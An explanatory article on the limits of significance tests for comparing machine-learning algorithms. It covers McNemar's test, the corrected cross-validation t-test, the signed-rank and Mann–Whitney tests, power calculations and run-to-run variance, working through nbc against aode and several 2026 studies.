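# Limits of significance tests for comparing machine-learning algorithms

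## How does a significance test choose between two algorithms?

A significance test is a statistical procedure that rejects, or fails to reject, a hypothesis about the source of some data. Machine-learning researchers use such tests to compare two learning algorithms, two trained models, or two optimisers (the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training). Typically one is new and the other is established, and the researcher wants to know whether the new one's better scores could be due to chance. The literature calls this practice null hypothesis significance testing (NHST).

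Machine learning adopted these tests from older experimental sciences, and two papers did much to settle which ones it uses. Dietterich's *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms* (1998) compared five tests for choosing between algorithms on a single data set. Demšar's *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (2006) recommended Wilcoxon's signed-rank test for comparisons across many data sets. Practice is still uneven. Williams's *A Review of and Best Practices for Comparing Machine Learning Models* (2026) reports a satisfactory comparison in only one of five papers that came up for review at a recent leading conference.

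### Why one score per algorithm is not enough

Suppose a researcher trains algorithms A and B once each, and A classifies 91% of the test examples correctly against B's 90%. Repeating the experiment could easily reverse the order. Dietterich lists four sources of random variation that could cause this. The test examples are a sample, and a different sample might suit B better. The training examples are also a sample, and adding or removing a few can greatly change the classifier that some algorithms, such as decision trees, produce. Many algorithms also make random choices. A neural network, for example, starts from random weights that strongly affect the final network. Finally, some of the test labels may be wrong, which limits how low any algorithm's error rate can go.

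A run is one training or execution of an algorithm with its own random seed, the number that fixes its random choices. Each run gives one score, drawn from the distribution of scores the algorithm could have obtained. Researchers want to compare some feature of the two algorithms' distributions, usually the mean, and one draw from each gives little information about it. In the terms of experimental design, Williams classifies the algorithm as a fixed factor, because the experimenter chose those two algorithms and is interested in them in particular. The training set, test set and seed are random factors, of interest only as samples of the possible ones. A comparison has to weigh the difference due to the algorithm against the variability due to the random factors.

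### The null hypothesis and the p-value

The null hypothesis, which the test may reject, is usually that the two algorithms perform equally. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed.

The simplest case is the sign test, which treats each data set as a coin toss. Suppose a researcher scores A and B on ten data sets and A wins on nine. If the algorithms are equally good, each toss is fair, and all 1,024 patterns of wins and losses are equally likely. Ten of those patterns give A nine wins and one gives it ten. Eleven more are just as lopsided in favour of B, so the p-value is 22/1,024, or about 0.021. This test is two-sided because it counts extreme results in both directions. A researcher who had decided beforehand to look only for an advantage of A would count 11 patterns and get half the p-value.

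The researcher chooses a significance threshold in advance, conventionally 0.05, and rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is at or below it. A Type I error, or false positive, is rejecting a true null hypothesis, and a Type II error is failing to reject a false one. The threshold limits only the rate of false positives. If the test's assumptions hold, a researcher who always uses 0.05 will reject at most 5% of true null hypotheses over many tests. The rate of Type II errors depends on the amount of data and the size of the difference, and it is usually described by the test's power, which is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when it is false. Readers often mistake the p-value for the probability that the two algorithms are equal, which the test does not calculate.

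A significance test requires knowing how the results would vary if the null hypothesis were true. This is easy to calculate for ten independent data sets when the null hypothesis treats each comparison as a fair coin flip. Most technical disputes about comparing algorithms concern cases where the variation is hard to determine.

### Paired and unpaired scores

Two sets of scores are paired when each score of A corresponds to one score of B. A drug trial can seldom give both treatments to the same patient under the same conditions, but a machine-learning experiment can give both algorithms the same training and test examples. Pairing matters because some tasks are harder than others. If A scores 60, 75 and 95 on three data sets and B scores 58, 74 and 93, each algorithm's scores range over 35 points, which hides A's advantage of one or two points. Subtracting B's scores from A's removes the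 effect of task difficulty and leaves differences of 2, 1 and 2. Williams notes that paired testing is generally more powerful for this reason.

Scores are unpaired when those from one algorithm don't correspond to particular scores from the other. For example, running one randomised optimiser 30 times and another 20 times, with a fresh seed for each run, gives two separate samples. Using the same seeds for both optimisers pairs the scores only if each seed fixes something the optimisers share, such as the order of the training examples.

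### One task or many

Dietterich distinguished nine statistical questions a comparison might address, and the most important division is between questions about a single application and questions about many. A company building an instrument to classify blood cells needs the best classifier for blood cells. Someone designing a mail program that learns to filter junk needs the algorithm that does best on junk mail, whichever user's messages it learns from. Much research seeks algorithms that work well on tasks nobody has tried yet.

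Comparing two algorithms on one task differs from comparing them across tasks in what counts as an observation. On one task, the observations are test examples or runs, and the conclusion applies to that task. Across tasks, the difference between the two algorithms on each data set is a single observation, and the conclusion applies to the population of tasks the data sets came from. Demšar's sample size is therefore the number of data sets, which is often well below 30, no matter how many examples each contains.

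Demšar gives a good argument against comparing two algorithms by testing each data set separately and counting the significant wins. If algorithm A beat algorithm B on every one of a thousand independent data sets, but never significantly, the count of significant wins would be zero. Luck could explain any one of these wins, but plainly not all thousand.

### Tests on a single data set

When there is enough data for a separate test set and each algorithm can run only once, Dietterich recommends McNemar's test. It compares b, the number of test examples that only algorithm A misclassifies, with c, the number that only algorithm B misclassifies, and ignores the rest. If the error rates are equal, b and c should be about the same, and the statistic (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time. With b = 40 and c = 25, the statistic is 196/65, or about 3.0, so the test does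 not reject the hypothesis that the error rates are equal. Because the test uses a single training set, it doesn't measure how much either algorithm's results would change with different training data.

Researchers with small data sets usually use cross-validation. In ten-fold cross-validation, they divide the data into ten parts, train both algorithms on nine, test them on the tenth, and repeat until each part has served once as the test set. This produces ten paired differences between the two algorithms' scores. Researchers can then apply Student's paired t-test, which divides the mean difference by an estimate of its standard error. The test assumes that the differences are independent, but they are not, because any two of the ten training sets share eight parts of the data.

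Dietterich gives an example of how the dependence arises. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives a new point the label of the closest training point. Suppose the data consist of a large cluster of one class and a small cluster of another, split into two halves. If the small cluster falls entirely into one half, the classifier does badly in both rounds. In one round its training half contains no points from the small class, and in the other it mislabels points near the small cluster. If the small cluster divides evenly, the classifier does better in both. The two scores rise and fall together, so they carry less information than two independent scores would.

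This causes too many false positives. Dietterich simulated two algorithms with the same overall error rate, one weak on the first half of the population and the other weak on the second half, so any rejection was a mistake. A t-test on repeated random splits into training and test data, then the most popular method in the field, did so badly that Dietterich advised against ever using it. The t-test on ten-fold cross-validation also rejected somewhat too often. For algorithms fast enough to run ten times, Dietterich recommended a new procedure, the 5×2 cv test, which repeats two-fold cross-validation five times. It uses the difference from a single fold as its numerator and the five repetitions only to estimate the variance.

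### The running example: nbc against aode

A different repair, the correlated t-test, keeps all the folds and corrects the standard error. *Time for a Change* (Benavoli, Corani and colleagues, 2016) applies it to a comparison of two classifiers that serves as a running example here. Naive Bayes (nbc) estimates the probability of each class by assuming that the features of an example are independent of one another within a class. The averaged one-dependence estimator (aode) relaxes this assumption by averaging over several models, in each of which all the features may depend on one chosen feature as well as on the class. Benavoli and colleagues measured the accuracy of both on 54 data sets from a public collection, repeating ten-fold cross-validation ten times with the same splits for both classifiers. Each data set therefore yields 100 paired differences, nbc's accuracy minus aode's.

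Write x̄ for the mean of the n differences, σ̂ for their standard deviation and ρ for the correlation between them. The correlated t-test computes

t = x̄ / √( σ̂² × (1/n + ρ/(1 − ρ)) )

and compares the result with Student's distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. With ρ = 0 this is the ordinary t-test. The difficulty is to find ρ, because Claude Nadeau and Yoshua Bengio proved that no unbiased estimate of it exists. They proposed a rule of thumb in its place: set ρ to the share of the data that goes into the test set, which in ten-fold cross-validation is 1/10. They derived the rule for random splits, and later researchers carried it over to cross-validation.

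On the "anneal" data set, which concerns the treatment of steel, nbc was on average 1.94 percentage points less accurate than aode. Here x̄ is −0.0194, σ̂ is 0.01583 and n is 100. The bracket is 0.01 + 0.111, so t is −3.52 and the two-sided p-value is 0.00065. Without the correction, the bracket would be 0.01 and t would be about −12, so assuming independence would have greatly overstated the evidence. Repeating cross-validation on the same examples increases n and makes the estimate more stable, but it adds no new examples. As n grows, 1/n shrinks towards zero but the 1/9 term stays, so the standard error never falls below a third of σ̂.

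Benavoli and colleagues ran this test separately on each of the 54 data sets and found a significant difference at the 0.05 threshold on 19 of them. Each result applies only to a single task. Deciding whether nbc or aode is better in general requires a test that treats the data sets themselves as the sample.

### Why Demšar recommended the signed-rank test

Dietterich had left that question open, calling it perhaps the most fundamental and difficult in machine learning. Demšar examined the 1999 to 2003 papers of the International Conference on Machine Learning and found 174 that compared at least two classifiers. Depending on the year, about a quarter to a half of these used some procedure for an overall comparison, and almost all the significance tests were t-tests.

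Demšar had three objections to a paired t-test over data sets. It averages the differences, which makes sense only if a one-point gain on a medical data set is worth the same as a one-point gain on handwriting. With fewer than about 30 data sets, it needs the differences to be roughly normal, and samples that small can't show whether they are. It is also sensitive to outliers. Suppose A beats B on all six data sets, by 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 20 points. Although the 20-point win favors A, it inflates the standard deviation so much that t is only 1.3 and the p-value about 0.25.

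The sign test avoids all three problems because it counts wins and ignores their sizes, but this discards a lot of information. With ten data sets, an algorithm must win on at least nine before the test rejects at 0.05. The signed-rank test keeps some of that information by replacing each difference with its rank by size, so larger differences count for more but no single one can dominate. For the six wins above, its two-sided p-value is 2/64, or 0.031.

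### The signed-rank test by hand

Benavoli and colleagues illustrate the statistic with four differences, −2, −1, 4 and 5. The test ranks them by size, ignoring the signs, and then adds up the ranks of the wins and the losses separately.

| Difference | Size | Rank | Counts towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 1 | losses |
| −2 | 2 | 2 | losses |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | wins |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | wins |

The ranks of the wins sum to 7 and those of the losses to 3. If the algorithms perform equally, each difference is equally likely to be positive or negative, so all 2⁴ = 16 ways of assigning signs to the four ranks are equally likely. Five of the 16 give the wins a rank sum of 7 or more: {3, 4}, {1, 2, 4}, {1, 3, 4}, {2, 3, 4} and all four together. Another five are at least as extreme in the opposite direction. The exact two-sided p-value is therefore 10/16 = 0.625, and the test does not reject the hypothesis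 that the algorithms perform equally. Even four wins out of four would have given 2/16 = 0.125, so the p-value cannot fall below 0.05 with only four pairs.

In a larger example, Demšar compared a decision-tree learner, C4.5, with a version that tuned one of its settings. He scored both on 14 data sets by the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a classifier ranks positive examples above negative ones. The tuned version won on ten data sets, lost on two and tied on two. Demšar splits the ranks of ties evenly between the two sides, which gives rank sums of 93 for the tuned version and 12 for the original. The critical value for 14 data sets is 21, and 12 is below it, so the test rejects the hypothesis that the two versions perform equally well. Because ties reduce the test's power, Demšar also advises against rounding scores to one or two decimals before the test.

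With more than about ten data sets, the rank sum of the wins, T, is approximately normal under the null hypothesis. For q data sets without ties, its mean is q(q + 1)/4 and its variance is q(q + 1)(2q + 1)/24, so a researcher can standardise T and get the p-value from the normal distribution.

Because the test does not require normality, researchers tend to forget that it does assume the differences are independent draws from a symmetric distribution. In *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation*, Ismail-Fawaz, Dempster and colleagues (2023) interpret the null hypothesis in the usual way, as a median difference of zero, which is safe only under symmetry. Suppose A loses on half of all tasks by up to 1 point and wins on the other half by up to 10. The median difference is zero, but nearly all the high ranks go to wins, so the test will reject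 the null hypothesis given enough data sets. A strict user would first test for symmetry, but Benavoli and colleagues point out that this makes the procedure cumbersome and that failing to reject symmetry would not establish it. In practice researchers, including Benavoli and colleagues, skip this step.

Dietterich had also pointed out in 1998 that the signed-rank test ignores the uncertainty in each individual comparison. Demšar responds by requiring enough experiments on each data set to give reliable scores, and by relying on the variation between data sets. This addresses the concern about false positives, because the data sets are independent even when the folds within them are not. But the test still ignores how precisely each difference was measured, so a two-point difference on a hundred examples gets the same rank as one on a hundred thousand.

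For three or more algorithms, Demšar recommended the Friedman test on average ranks, followed by the Nemenyi test for each pair. The Nemenyi result for two algorithms can change when a third is added to or removed from the study. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues report that researchers increasingly use the signed-rank test for the pairs instead. That test uses only the scores of the two algorithms being compared, although the usual corrections for running many tests make the result depend somewhat on the other algorithms.

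### The Mann–Whitney test for unpaired scores

When the scores are unpaired, there are no differences to rank, and the usual choice is the Mann–Whitney test. It compares every score from A with every score from B and counts how often A's is lower. For example, if three runs of optimiser A end with errors of 3, 5 and 6, and three runs of B with 4, 7 and 8, A's error is lower in 7 of the 9 pairings. If both samples came from the same distribution, each of the 20 ways of choosing which three of the six values belong to A would be equally likely. Four of them give a count of 7 or more and four give a count of 2 or less, so the two-sided p-value is 8/20 = 0.4. Like the signed-rank test, it uses only the order of values, so making the worst score even worse would not change the result.

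### The result over 54 data sets

The scores for nbc and aode are paired, and the signed-rank test applies to the 54 mean differences, one for each data set. nbc was less accurate than aode on 44 data sets, more accurate on eight, and tied on two. Its largest loss was 16.9 percentage points and its largest win 4.4. Without the two ties, the remaining 52 ranks add up to 1,378. Under the null hypothesis, the ranks of nbc's wins should add up to about half of that, 689, but they add up to 162. The standardised statistic is −4.8, and Benavoli and colleagues report a p-value of about 10⁻⁶, so the test rejects the hypothesis that nbc and aode perform equally.

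## What does a result that is not significant tell us?

The signed-rank test rejected the hypothesis that nbc and aode perform equally over all 54 data sets together, but the correlated t-test did not reject it on 35 of the individual data sets. When the test does not reject, the classifiers may perform almost identically on that data set, or they may differ but the data are too few or too noisy to show it. The p-value is large in both cases, so it does not distinguish them.

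### Two data sets with similar p-values

The correlated t-test gives similar p-values on two data sets, 0.622 on "audiology" (hearing disorders) and 0.598 on "breast-cancer". Benavoli and colleagues plotted the 100 differences in accuracy behind each result. On audiology, practically all of them lie within one percentage point of zero, so the two classifiers seem to perform almost identically. On breast-cancer, the differences are much more spread out, so they are weaker evidence that the classifiers perform alike. Even the Bayesian analysis that Benavoli and colleagues prefer is inconclusive on both data sets.

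Two very different results can have the same p-value because the t-statistic is the mean difference divided by its standard error. Suppose the mean difference is 0.1 points with a standard error of 0.2 on one data set, and 2 points with a standard error of 4 on another. Both give t = 0.5 and a p-value of about 0.62. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.3 to 0.5 points for the first difference and from about −6 to 10 for the second. The first interval excludes any difference large enough to matter, while the second is so wide that it excludes very little.

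Researchers often read a result that is not significant as proof that the algorithms perform equally. Benavoli and colleagues quote a published paper that reports no significant difference at the 0.05 level and calls this "quite a remarkable conclusion." But that result does not justify any conclusion about whether the algorithms differ. Similarly, p = 0.622 does not mean there is a 62.2% probability that the classifiers perform the same.

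Non-significant results are common. Benavoli and colleagues compared five classifiers in all ten pairings on the 54 data sets, and the test failed to reject in 341 of the 540 comparisons (63%). It failed to reject on 27 of the 54 data sets for nbc against j48, a decision tree, and on 50 for j48 against a slightly modified version of itself. Near-equality plausibly explains the results for the last pair, but a failure to reject does not distinguish that pair from the others.

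A non-significant difference is even easier to mistake for equal performance when there are fewer observations. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, point out that claims of equal performance often rest on a non-significant difference between two or three runs of each method. *Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition* (2026) does not make this claim, although its three variants of an image-recognition system, each run three times, all had mean accuracies between 85.1% and 85.3%. The 95% interval for one of the differences ran from −1.8 to 1.7 points, and the paper concludes that it has measured the variation "without establishing equivalent performance".

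### Power

Power, the probability that a test rejects a false null hypothesis, has a different value for every size of real difference.

Suppose two optimisers have normally distributed scores with the same standard deviation σ, and the mean of one is 0.2σ better. The difference between one run of each has a standard deviation of σ√2, so the better optimiser beats the other in a single pair of runs with probability Φ(0.2/√2), or about 56%, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

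With 20 runs of each optimiser, the standard error of the difference between the two means is σ√(2/20), or 0.316σ, so the true difference is only 0.63 standard errors. A two-sided test at the 0.05 threshold rejects when the observed difference is more than about 1.96 standard errors from zero. The observed difference is above 1.96 standard errors about 9% of the time. It is below −1.96 about 0.5% of the time, and the test then rejects in favour of the wrong optimiser. The power is the total of the two, about 10%.

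For a power of 80%, the true difference must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors, because a normal variable falls no more than 0.84 standard deviations below its mean 80% of the time. Solving for the number of runs n of each optimiser gives

n = 2 × (2.80 × σ/Δ)²

where Δ is the true difference. With Δ = 0.2σ, n is about 390. The Mann–Whitney test needs about 5% more if the scores are normal. Because the formula squares Δ, halving the difference quadruples the number of runs.

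A non-significant result can be very weak evidence. With 20 runs each, the test fails to reject 95% of the time if the optimisers are equal and 90% of the time if they differ by 0.2σ. These rates are so close that failing to reject hardly helps us decide between the two. With 390 runs each, the rates are 95% and 20%, so failing to reject is fair evidence against a difference of 0.2σ. It is still poor evidence against a smaller difference, because the power to detect 0.05σ is only about 11%.

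### Samples too small to reject

Rank tests are also limited because they can produce only a finite set of p-values. The signed-rank test cannot reject at 0.05 with five or fewer pairs, since its smallest two-sided p-value with five pairs is 2/32 = 0.0625. The Mann–Whitney test can reach smaller values because there are 252 ways to divide ten scores into two groups of five, but only 32 ways to assign five signs.

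| Runs of each algorithm | Smallest p-value, signed-rank (paired) | Smallest p-value, Mann–Whitney (unpaired) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 0.0625 | 0.0079 |
| 6 | 0.031 | 0.0022 |

*What Makes an Efficient VLA?* (2026) reports the success rates of two robot-control models, each trained with the same five seeds. One model had the higher success rate on every seed, by between 0.5 and 1.7 percentage points. The two models' scores rose and fell together across seeds, so it makes sense to pair them. The two-sided signed-rank test gives a p-value of 0.0625, the lowest possible with five pairs. A paired t-test gives about 0.006 because it uses the sizes of the differences as well as their order, but it assumes that the differences are normally distributed, which five values are too few to check.

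Nugent and Deng (2026), in *Procedural Adversarial Learning*, trained vision models on scenes that a search algorithm had identified as difficult, then measured the worst error that a stronger search could find. They compared their method with four others on four tasks, using five runs of each method and the Mann–Whitney test. In 13 of the 16 comparisons, every run of their method beat every run of the rival, which gives 0.0079, the smallest p-value possible with five runs each. The other three comparisons were on estimating the orientation of surfaces, and their p-values were 0.056, 0.15 and 0.15. On this task, their method had an average worst error of 27 degrees, against 37 to 43 for the three rivals. Four of its runs scored between 19 and 28 degrees, but one scored 44. If one run loses to all five of a rival's runs and the other four beat them all, the p-value rises from 0.0079 to 0.15.

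Correcting for many comparisons makes it even harder to reject the null hypothesis. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.0031 for 16 comparisons. Five unpaired runs of each method cannot reach that threshold, however large the difference between the methods.

The correction matters even with thousands of observations. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed a published ranking of nine language models on MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 multiple-choice questions. After a correction for all 36 pairs of models, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. The smallest of the three, 0.8 points, has a p-value of about 0.03 if tested alone. Chandrahas had only the average scores, which had to be treated as unpaired, so a paired test on the individual answers might show significant differences between more of the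 models.

### How much scores vary between runs

Whether the number of runs is enough depends on σ, which few researchers measured for a long time. In 2018 Henderson and colleagues showed that results in deep reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, can change with the random seed. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer applied power calculations to this problem the same year. In 2021 Bouthillier and colleagues separated the sources of variation in benchmark results, including data sampling, initial weights and the order of the training data, and found that the variation was often as large as the improvements that papers reported. Knopov and Shvai recount other work from the same period. Dodge and colleagues in 2020 and Picard in 2021 measured the spread that the training seed alone causes, using thousands of runs between them. Agarwal and colleagues in 2021 recommended interval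 estimates for reinforcement-learning benchmarks with few runs. In 2024 Miller applied power calculations to the evaluation of language models.

The problem persists in newer systems. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested language-model agents that repair bugs in real software. They ran each of 12 configurations ten times on the 500 tasks of a standard benchmark, SWE-Bench-Verified. With identical settings, a configuration's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the sampling temperature to zero, which in theory makes a model's output deterministic, did not remove the variation. In one case, two runs produced the same first 93 tokens of reasoning, then worded the next step differently, and one fixed the bug while the other broke the program.

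Training adds variation of its own. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a 36-billion-parameter language model to reason in Greek. After weeks of comparing training data and recipes, they repeated one configuration, changing only the seed. The three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This range was larger than any effect of data or recipe they had measured in single runs, and it invalidated five conclusions they had already written down.

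The size of the variation also depends on what the researcher measures. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks to recognise handwritten digits. The networks' accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.057 points. Their certified robustness, the share of inputs for which a verification program can prove that no small change alters the network's answer, had a standard deviation of up to 28.9 points. That figure is the largest over several sizes of change and comes from 100 test inputs, but on a second data set, of images of Mars, the standard deviation still reached 11.8 points. Eleven papers that Le and Cao surveyed claimed improvements of 2 to 10 points in certified robustness without giving confidence intervals.

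### Does cross-validation reduce the variation?

Repeating cross-validation makes an algorithm's average score steadier. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau, 2026) measures this as a "sample gain", the factor by which a single test set would have to grow to give an equally steady score. With 200 random train-test splits of simulated data, the gain was about 5 for ridge regression, a simple linear method, and 15 for a method that uses random features. With 20 splits, the gain was up to about 11 on medical images and restaurant and shop reviews. Retraining many times on one fixed split can't achieve this, because it uses the same test examples each time.

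Steadier scores also put algorithms in the right order more often. Eve and colleagues established the true order of three image classifiers using 50 repetitions and a separate set of about 245,000 images, then checked how often a small study found that order. With 240 training images, using 20 splits instead of one increased the share of repetitions that ranked the two closest classifiers correctly from 46% to 82%.

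The extra splits barely helped the significance test. In nine of the 14 comparisons where the classifiers really differed, the corrected t-test on 20 splits found no significant difference in the right direction in any of the 50 repetitions. Even in the two comparisons where it did best, it found one only about 30% of the time. For one pair trained on 400 images, the average over 20 splits ranked the two classifiers correctly in every repetition, but the test found a significant difference in only 10% of them.

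The cause is the same lower limit on the standard error that applies to ten-fold cross-validation. Eve and colleagues held out 20% of the data in each split, so the bracket in the formula is 1/K + 0.25 for K splits, and the standard error never falls below half the standard deviation of the differences, however large K is. Removing the correction would bring back the false positives it prevents. When Eve and colleagues compared each classifier with itself, the corrected test rejected in less than 3% of cases on average, so it was conservative. Their data sets had between 30 and 800 examples, and at those sizes only more data would have raised the power.

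### Is the fault in the experiments?

A defender of significance tests can reply that these experiments failed because they were underpowered. A researcher who had calculated the power in advance would have known that 20 runs are too few to reliably detect a difference of 0.2σ. Nugent and Deng's results support this view well. After their three non-significant results, they repeated the experiment with 15 runs and concluded from the variance they measured that the original five-run test had a power of only about 0.3. The average error of their method was again 27 degrees, but this time every p-value was 0.002 or less. Repeating an experiment because its result was not significant raises the chance of a false positive, but these p-values are small enough to remain significant after a correction for that.

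The reply is right about cases like this one but is weaker when the difference is small or absent. If two algorithms perform equally, a test at the 0.05 threshold will fail to reject 95% of the time however many runs there are, so no amount of data lets the researcher conclude from the test alone that they are equal. The researcher must also show that the experiment had enough power to detect any difference that matters, which requires deciding how large such a difference would be. The significance test doesn't use that size, but equivalence tests do, and they have their own sample size requirements.

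Power calculations also need an estimate of σ. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends getting one from a pilot experiment of about ten runs. Smaller pilots are nearly useless for this. Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimated a standard deviation of 4.4 points from their three runs, with a 95% interval of 2.3 to 27.7. Detecting a difference of 6.3 points with 90% power would require 3 runs of each recipe if σ were 2.3, and about 400 if it were 27.7.

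Calculating a finished experiment's power from the observed difference also does not help interpret a result that is not significant. For a test based on the normal distribution, the p-value determines this power, so the calculation adds no information. A p-value of exactly 0.05 always gives a power of about 50%, and any larger p-value gives less.

### What more runs can buy

Three of the 2026 papers calculated how many runs their own comparisons would need.

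| Comparison | Standard deviation between runs | Difference to detect | Runs of each | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug-fixing agents (Bjarnason and colleagues) | 1.5 points | 2 points | 9 | 80% |
| | | 1 point | 36 | 80% |
| Greek reasoning (Kirouane and Petrocheilos) | 4.4 points | 6.3 points | 11 | 90% |
| | | 3.2 points | 40 | 90% |
| Grid-world agents (Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*) | 8 to 9 points | 10 points | 11, paired | 80% |
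| | | 5 points | 43, paired | 80% |

All three used formulas that treat σ as known, so the smallest of these numbers are somewhat optimistic.

More runs help only if differences between runs are the main source of noise. Reveron-Fonseca trained 30 pairs of small agents to find an object on a grid, one of each pair with a memory and one without, and separated the effects of the training seed, the map and luck during evaluation. Most of the variation in the final success rate came from the seed, so evaluating each trained agent three times instead of once only reduced the number of pairs needed to detect a 5-point difference from 43 to 36. Most of the variation in a yes-or-no verdict on whether an agent had learned the task came from evaluation, and the extra evaluations halved the number of pairs needed to detect a 10-point difference, from 93 to 46. The number of maps limited conclusions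 about maps outside the test set. Estimating the gap between the agents to within 5 points took 21 pairs on the fixed test maps and 178 for maps in general.

Whether such numbers of runs are practical depends on how much computation each run takes. Reveron-Fonseca's agents trained in about five or six minutes each on a laptop, so 43 pairs take about eight hours. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that detecting a one-point difference between two bug-fixing agents takes 36 runs of each, or 36,000 attempts at repairing a bug. That is about 15 billion tokens at the average attempt length in their study. Kirouane and Petrocheilos's comparisons required 11 or 40 training runs per recipe, and they write, "We could not afford either."

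They turned to studying effects large enough to show up in a few runs. None of 1,000 reasoning traces was in Greek before fine-tuning, and about 98% were afterwards. The typical trace was entirely in Greek with all three seeds, including the one whose accuracy had collapsed.

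## What does a significant result fail to tell us?

The signed-rank test rejected the null hypothesis for nbc and aode over 54 data sets, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁶. Even a p-value that small does not measure how likely the classifiers are to differ, how large the difference is, whether it matters in practice, or whether a repeat of the experiment would give the same result, although readers often interpret it in these ways.

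These misreadings are so common that the American Statistical Association published a statement about them in 2016, its first on a specific matter of statistical practice. *The ASA Statement on p-Values*, by Wasserstein and Lazar, reports that the association consulted more than two dozen experts, who disagreed intensely on some points. They agreed that a p-value can indicate how incompatible the data are with a specified model, such as one in which two algorithms perform equally, but that it does not measure the probability that a hypothesis is true, the size of an effect or the importance of a result. Wasserstein and Lazar add that statisticians had been giving the same warnings for decades "to little avail".

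### The probability that the algorithms are equal

Benavoli and colleagues quote a published paper that concludes, "at the 90% confidence level", that its method significantly outperforms the others. This does not mean the method has a 90% probability of being better, because the p-value is calculated on the assumption that the algorithms are equal. To find the probability that they are equal, given the data, a researcher also needs the test's power and the base rate, which is how often the algorithms in such comparisons really differ.

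Suppose we compare pairs of algorithms 1,000 times, and the algorithms really differ in 100 of these comparisons. A test with 80% power detects 80 of the differences. In the other 900 comparisons the algorithms are equal, and a test at the 0.05 threshold gives a significant result in 45 of them. Of the 125 significant results, 45, or 36%, are therefore false positives. The table repeats the calculation for other base rates and powers.

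| Real differences per 1,000 comparisons | Power | Significant and real | Significant but false | Share of significant results that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 80% | 400 | 25 | 6% |
| 500 | 30% | 150 | 25 | 14% |
| 500 | 10% | 50 | 25 | 33% |
| 100 | 80% | 80 | 45 | 36% |
| 100 | 30% | 30 | 45 | 60% |
| 100 | 10% | 10 | 45 | 82% |

With the same 0.05 threshold, the share of significant results that are false ranges from 6% to 82%. The lower powers are realistic. Nugent and Deng estimated a power of about 30% for their five-run experiment, and a comparison of two optimisers with 20 runs each has a power of about 10% when the true difference is 0.2σ. Nobody knows the base rate, the share of tested differences that are real, for machine learning as a whole, but it is probably low for someone who tries dozens of small changes to a training recipe and tests each one.

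The table counts every p-value of 0.05 or less, but a p-value just below 0.05 is weaker evidence than a very small one. With 80% power, a value just below 0.05 is only about 2.4 times as likely when there is a real difference as when there is none. Even if half of all comparisons involve a real difference, about 29% of the results with a p-value that close to 0.05 are false positives. Bayes factors, a proposed replacement for p-values, are ratios of this kind.

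One response is to lower the threshold. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026) traces the debate that followed the association's statement. Benjamin and colleagues proposed in 2018 that claims of new discoveries should require a p-value below 0.005. Lakens and colleagues replied that researchers should instead justify each threshold by the consequences of errors, the plausibility of the hypothesis and the sample size. Suppose 100 of 1,000 comparisons involve real differences and the test has 80% power at the 0.05 threshold. Moving to 0.005 would reduce the false positives from 45 to about 5, but it would also reduce the number of real differences detected from 80 to about 50.

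### Can two algorithms be exactly equal?

The table assumes that many pairs of algorithms perform exactly equally. Benavoli and colleagues argue that this practically never happens, because two different classifiers will always differ at least slightly in accuracy. If so, rejecting the null hypothesis only confirms what the researcher already knew, and anyone can reject it with enough data. Drummond raised the same objection in 2006 in *Machine Learning as an Experimental Science (Revisited)*, adding that a one-sided test does not avoid it, because the advantage it detects may still be arbitrarily small.

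For example, suppose two classifiers disagree on 2% of test examples, and the first is right on slightly more of these, making it 0.1 percentage points more accurate. The table shows the results of McNemar's test on three test sets where the classifiers differ by exactly this much.

| Test examples | Only the first is right | Only the second is right | Difference in accuracy | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
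| 10,000 | 105 | 95 | 0.1 points | 0.52 |
| 100,000 | 1,050 | 950 | 0.1 points | 0.027 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,500 | 9,500 | 0.1 points | about 2 × 10⁻¹² |

The difference stays the same, and only the amount of data changes. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) makes a similar argument about tests of whether a classifier's stated probabilities match how often it is right. Real data never fit a theoretical distribution perfectly, so a large enough sample will always lead to rejection.

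The argument has exceptions. A null hypothesis of exact equality is true when a researcher compares a classifier with itself, as Eve and colleagues did to check their test, or when a bug leaves a supposed improvement switched off. The p-value for nbc against aode was 1.000 on two of the 54 data sets, "hayes-roth" and "labor", so their average accuracies on those two were the same or nearly the same. This doesn't prove that they are equal in general, since more data might reveal a difference. But the argument is convincing for algorithms that work differently.

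The claim that the null hypothesis is always false also conflicts with another of Benavoli and colleagues' complaints, that a significance test doesn't give the probability that the null hypothesis is true. If it is always false, that probability is zero and we don't need an experiment to find it. The two complaints are compatible only if the question is whether the algorithms are equal for practical purposes. The base-rate table then still works for small experiments, because the test rejects about as rarely when the difference is negligible as when it is exactly zero. If the true difference is 0.02σ, the test rejects about 5% of the time with 20 runs of each optimiser and 80% of the time with 39,200 runs of each. In the larger experiment, most of the "false" results would be negligible differences that the test had correctly detected.

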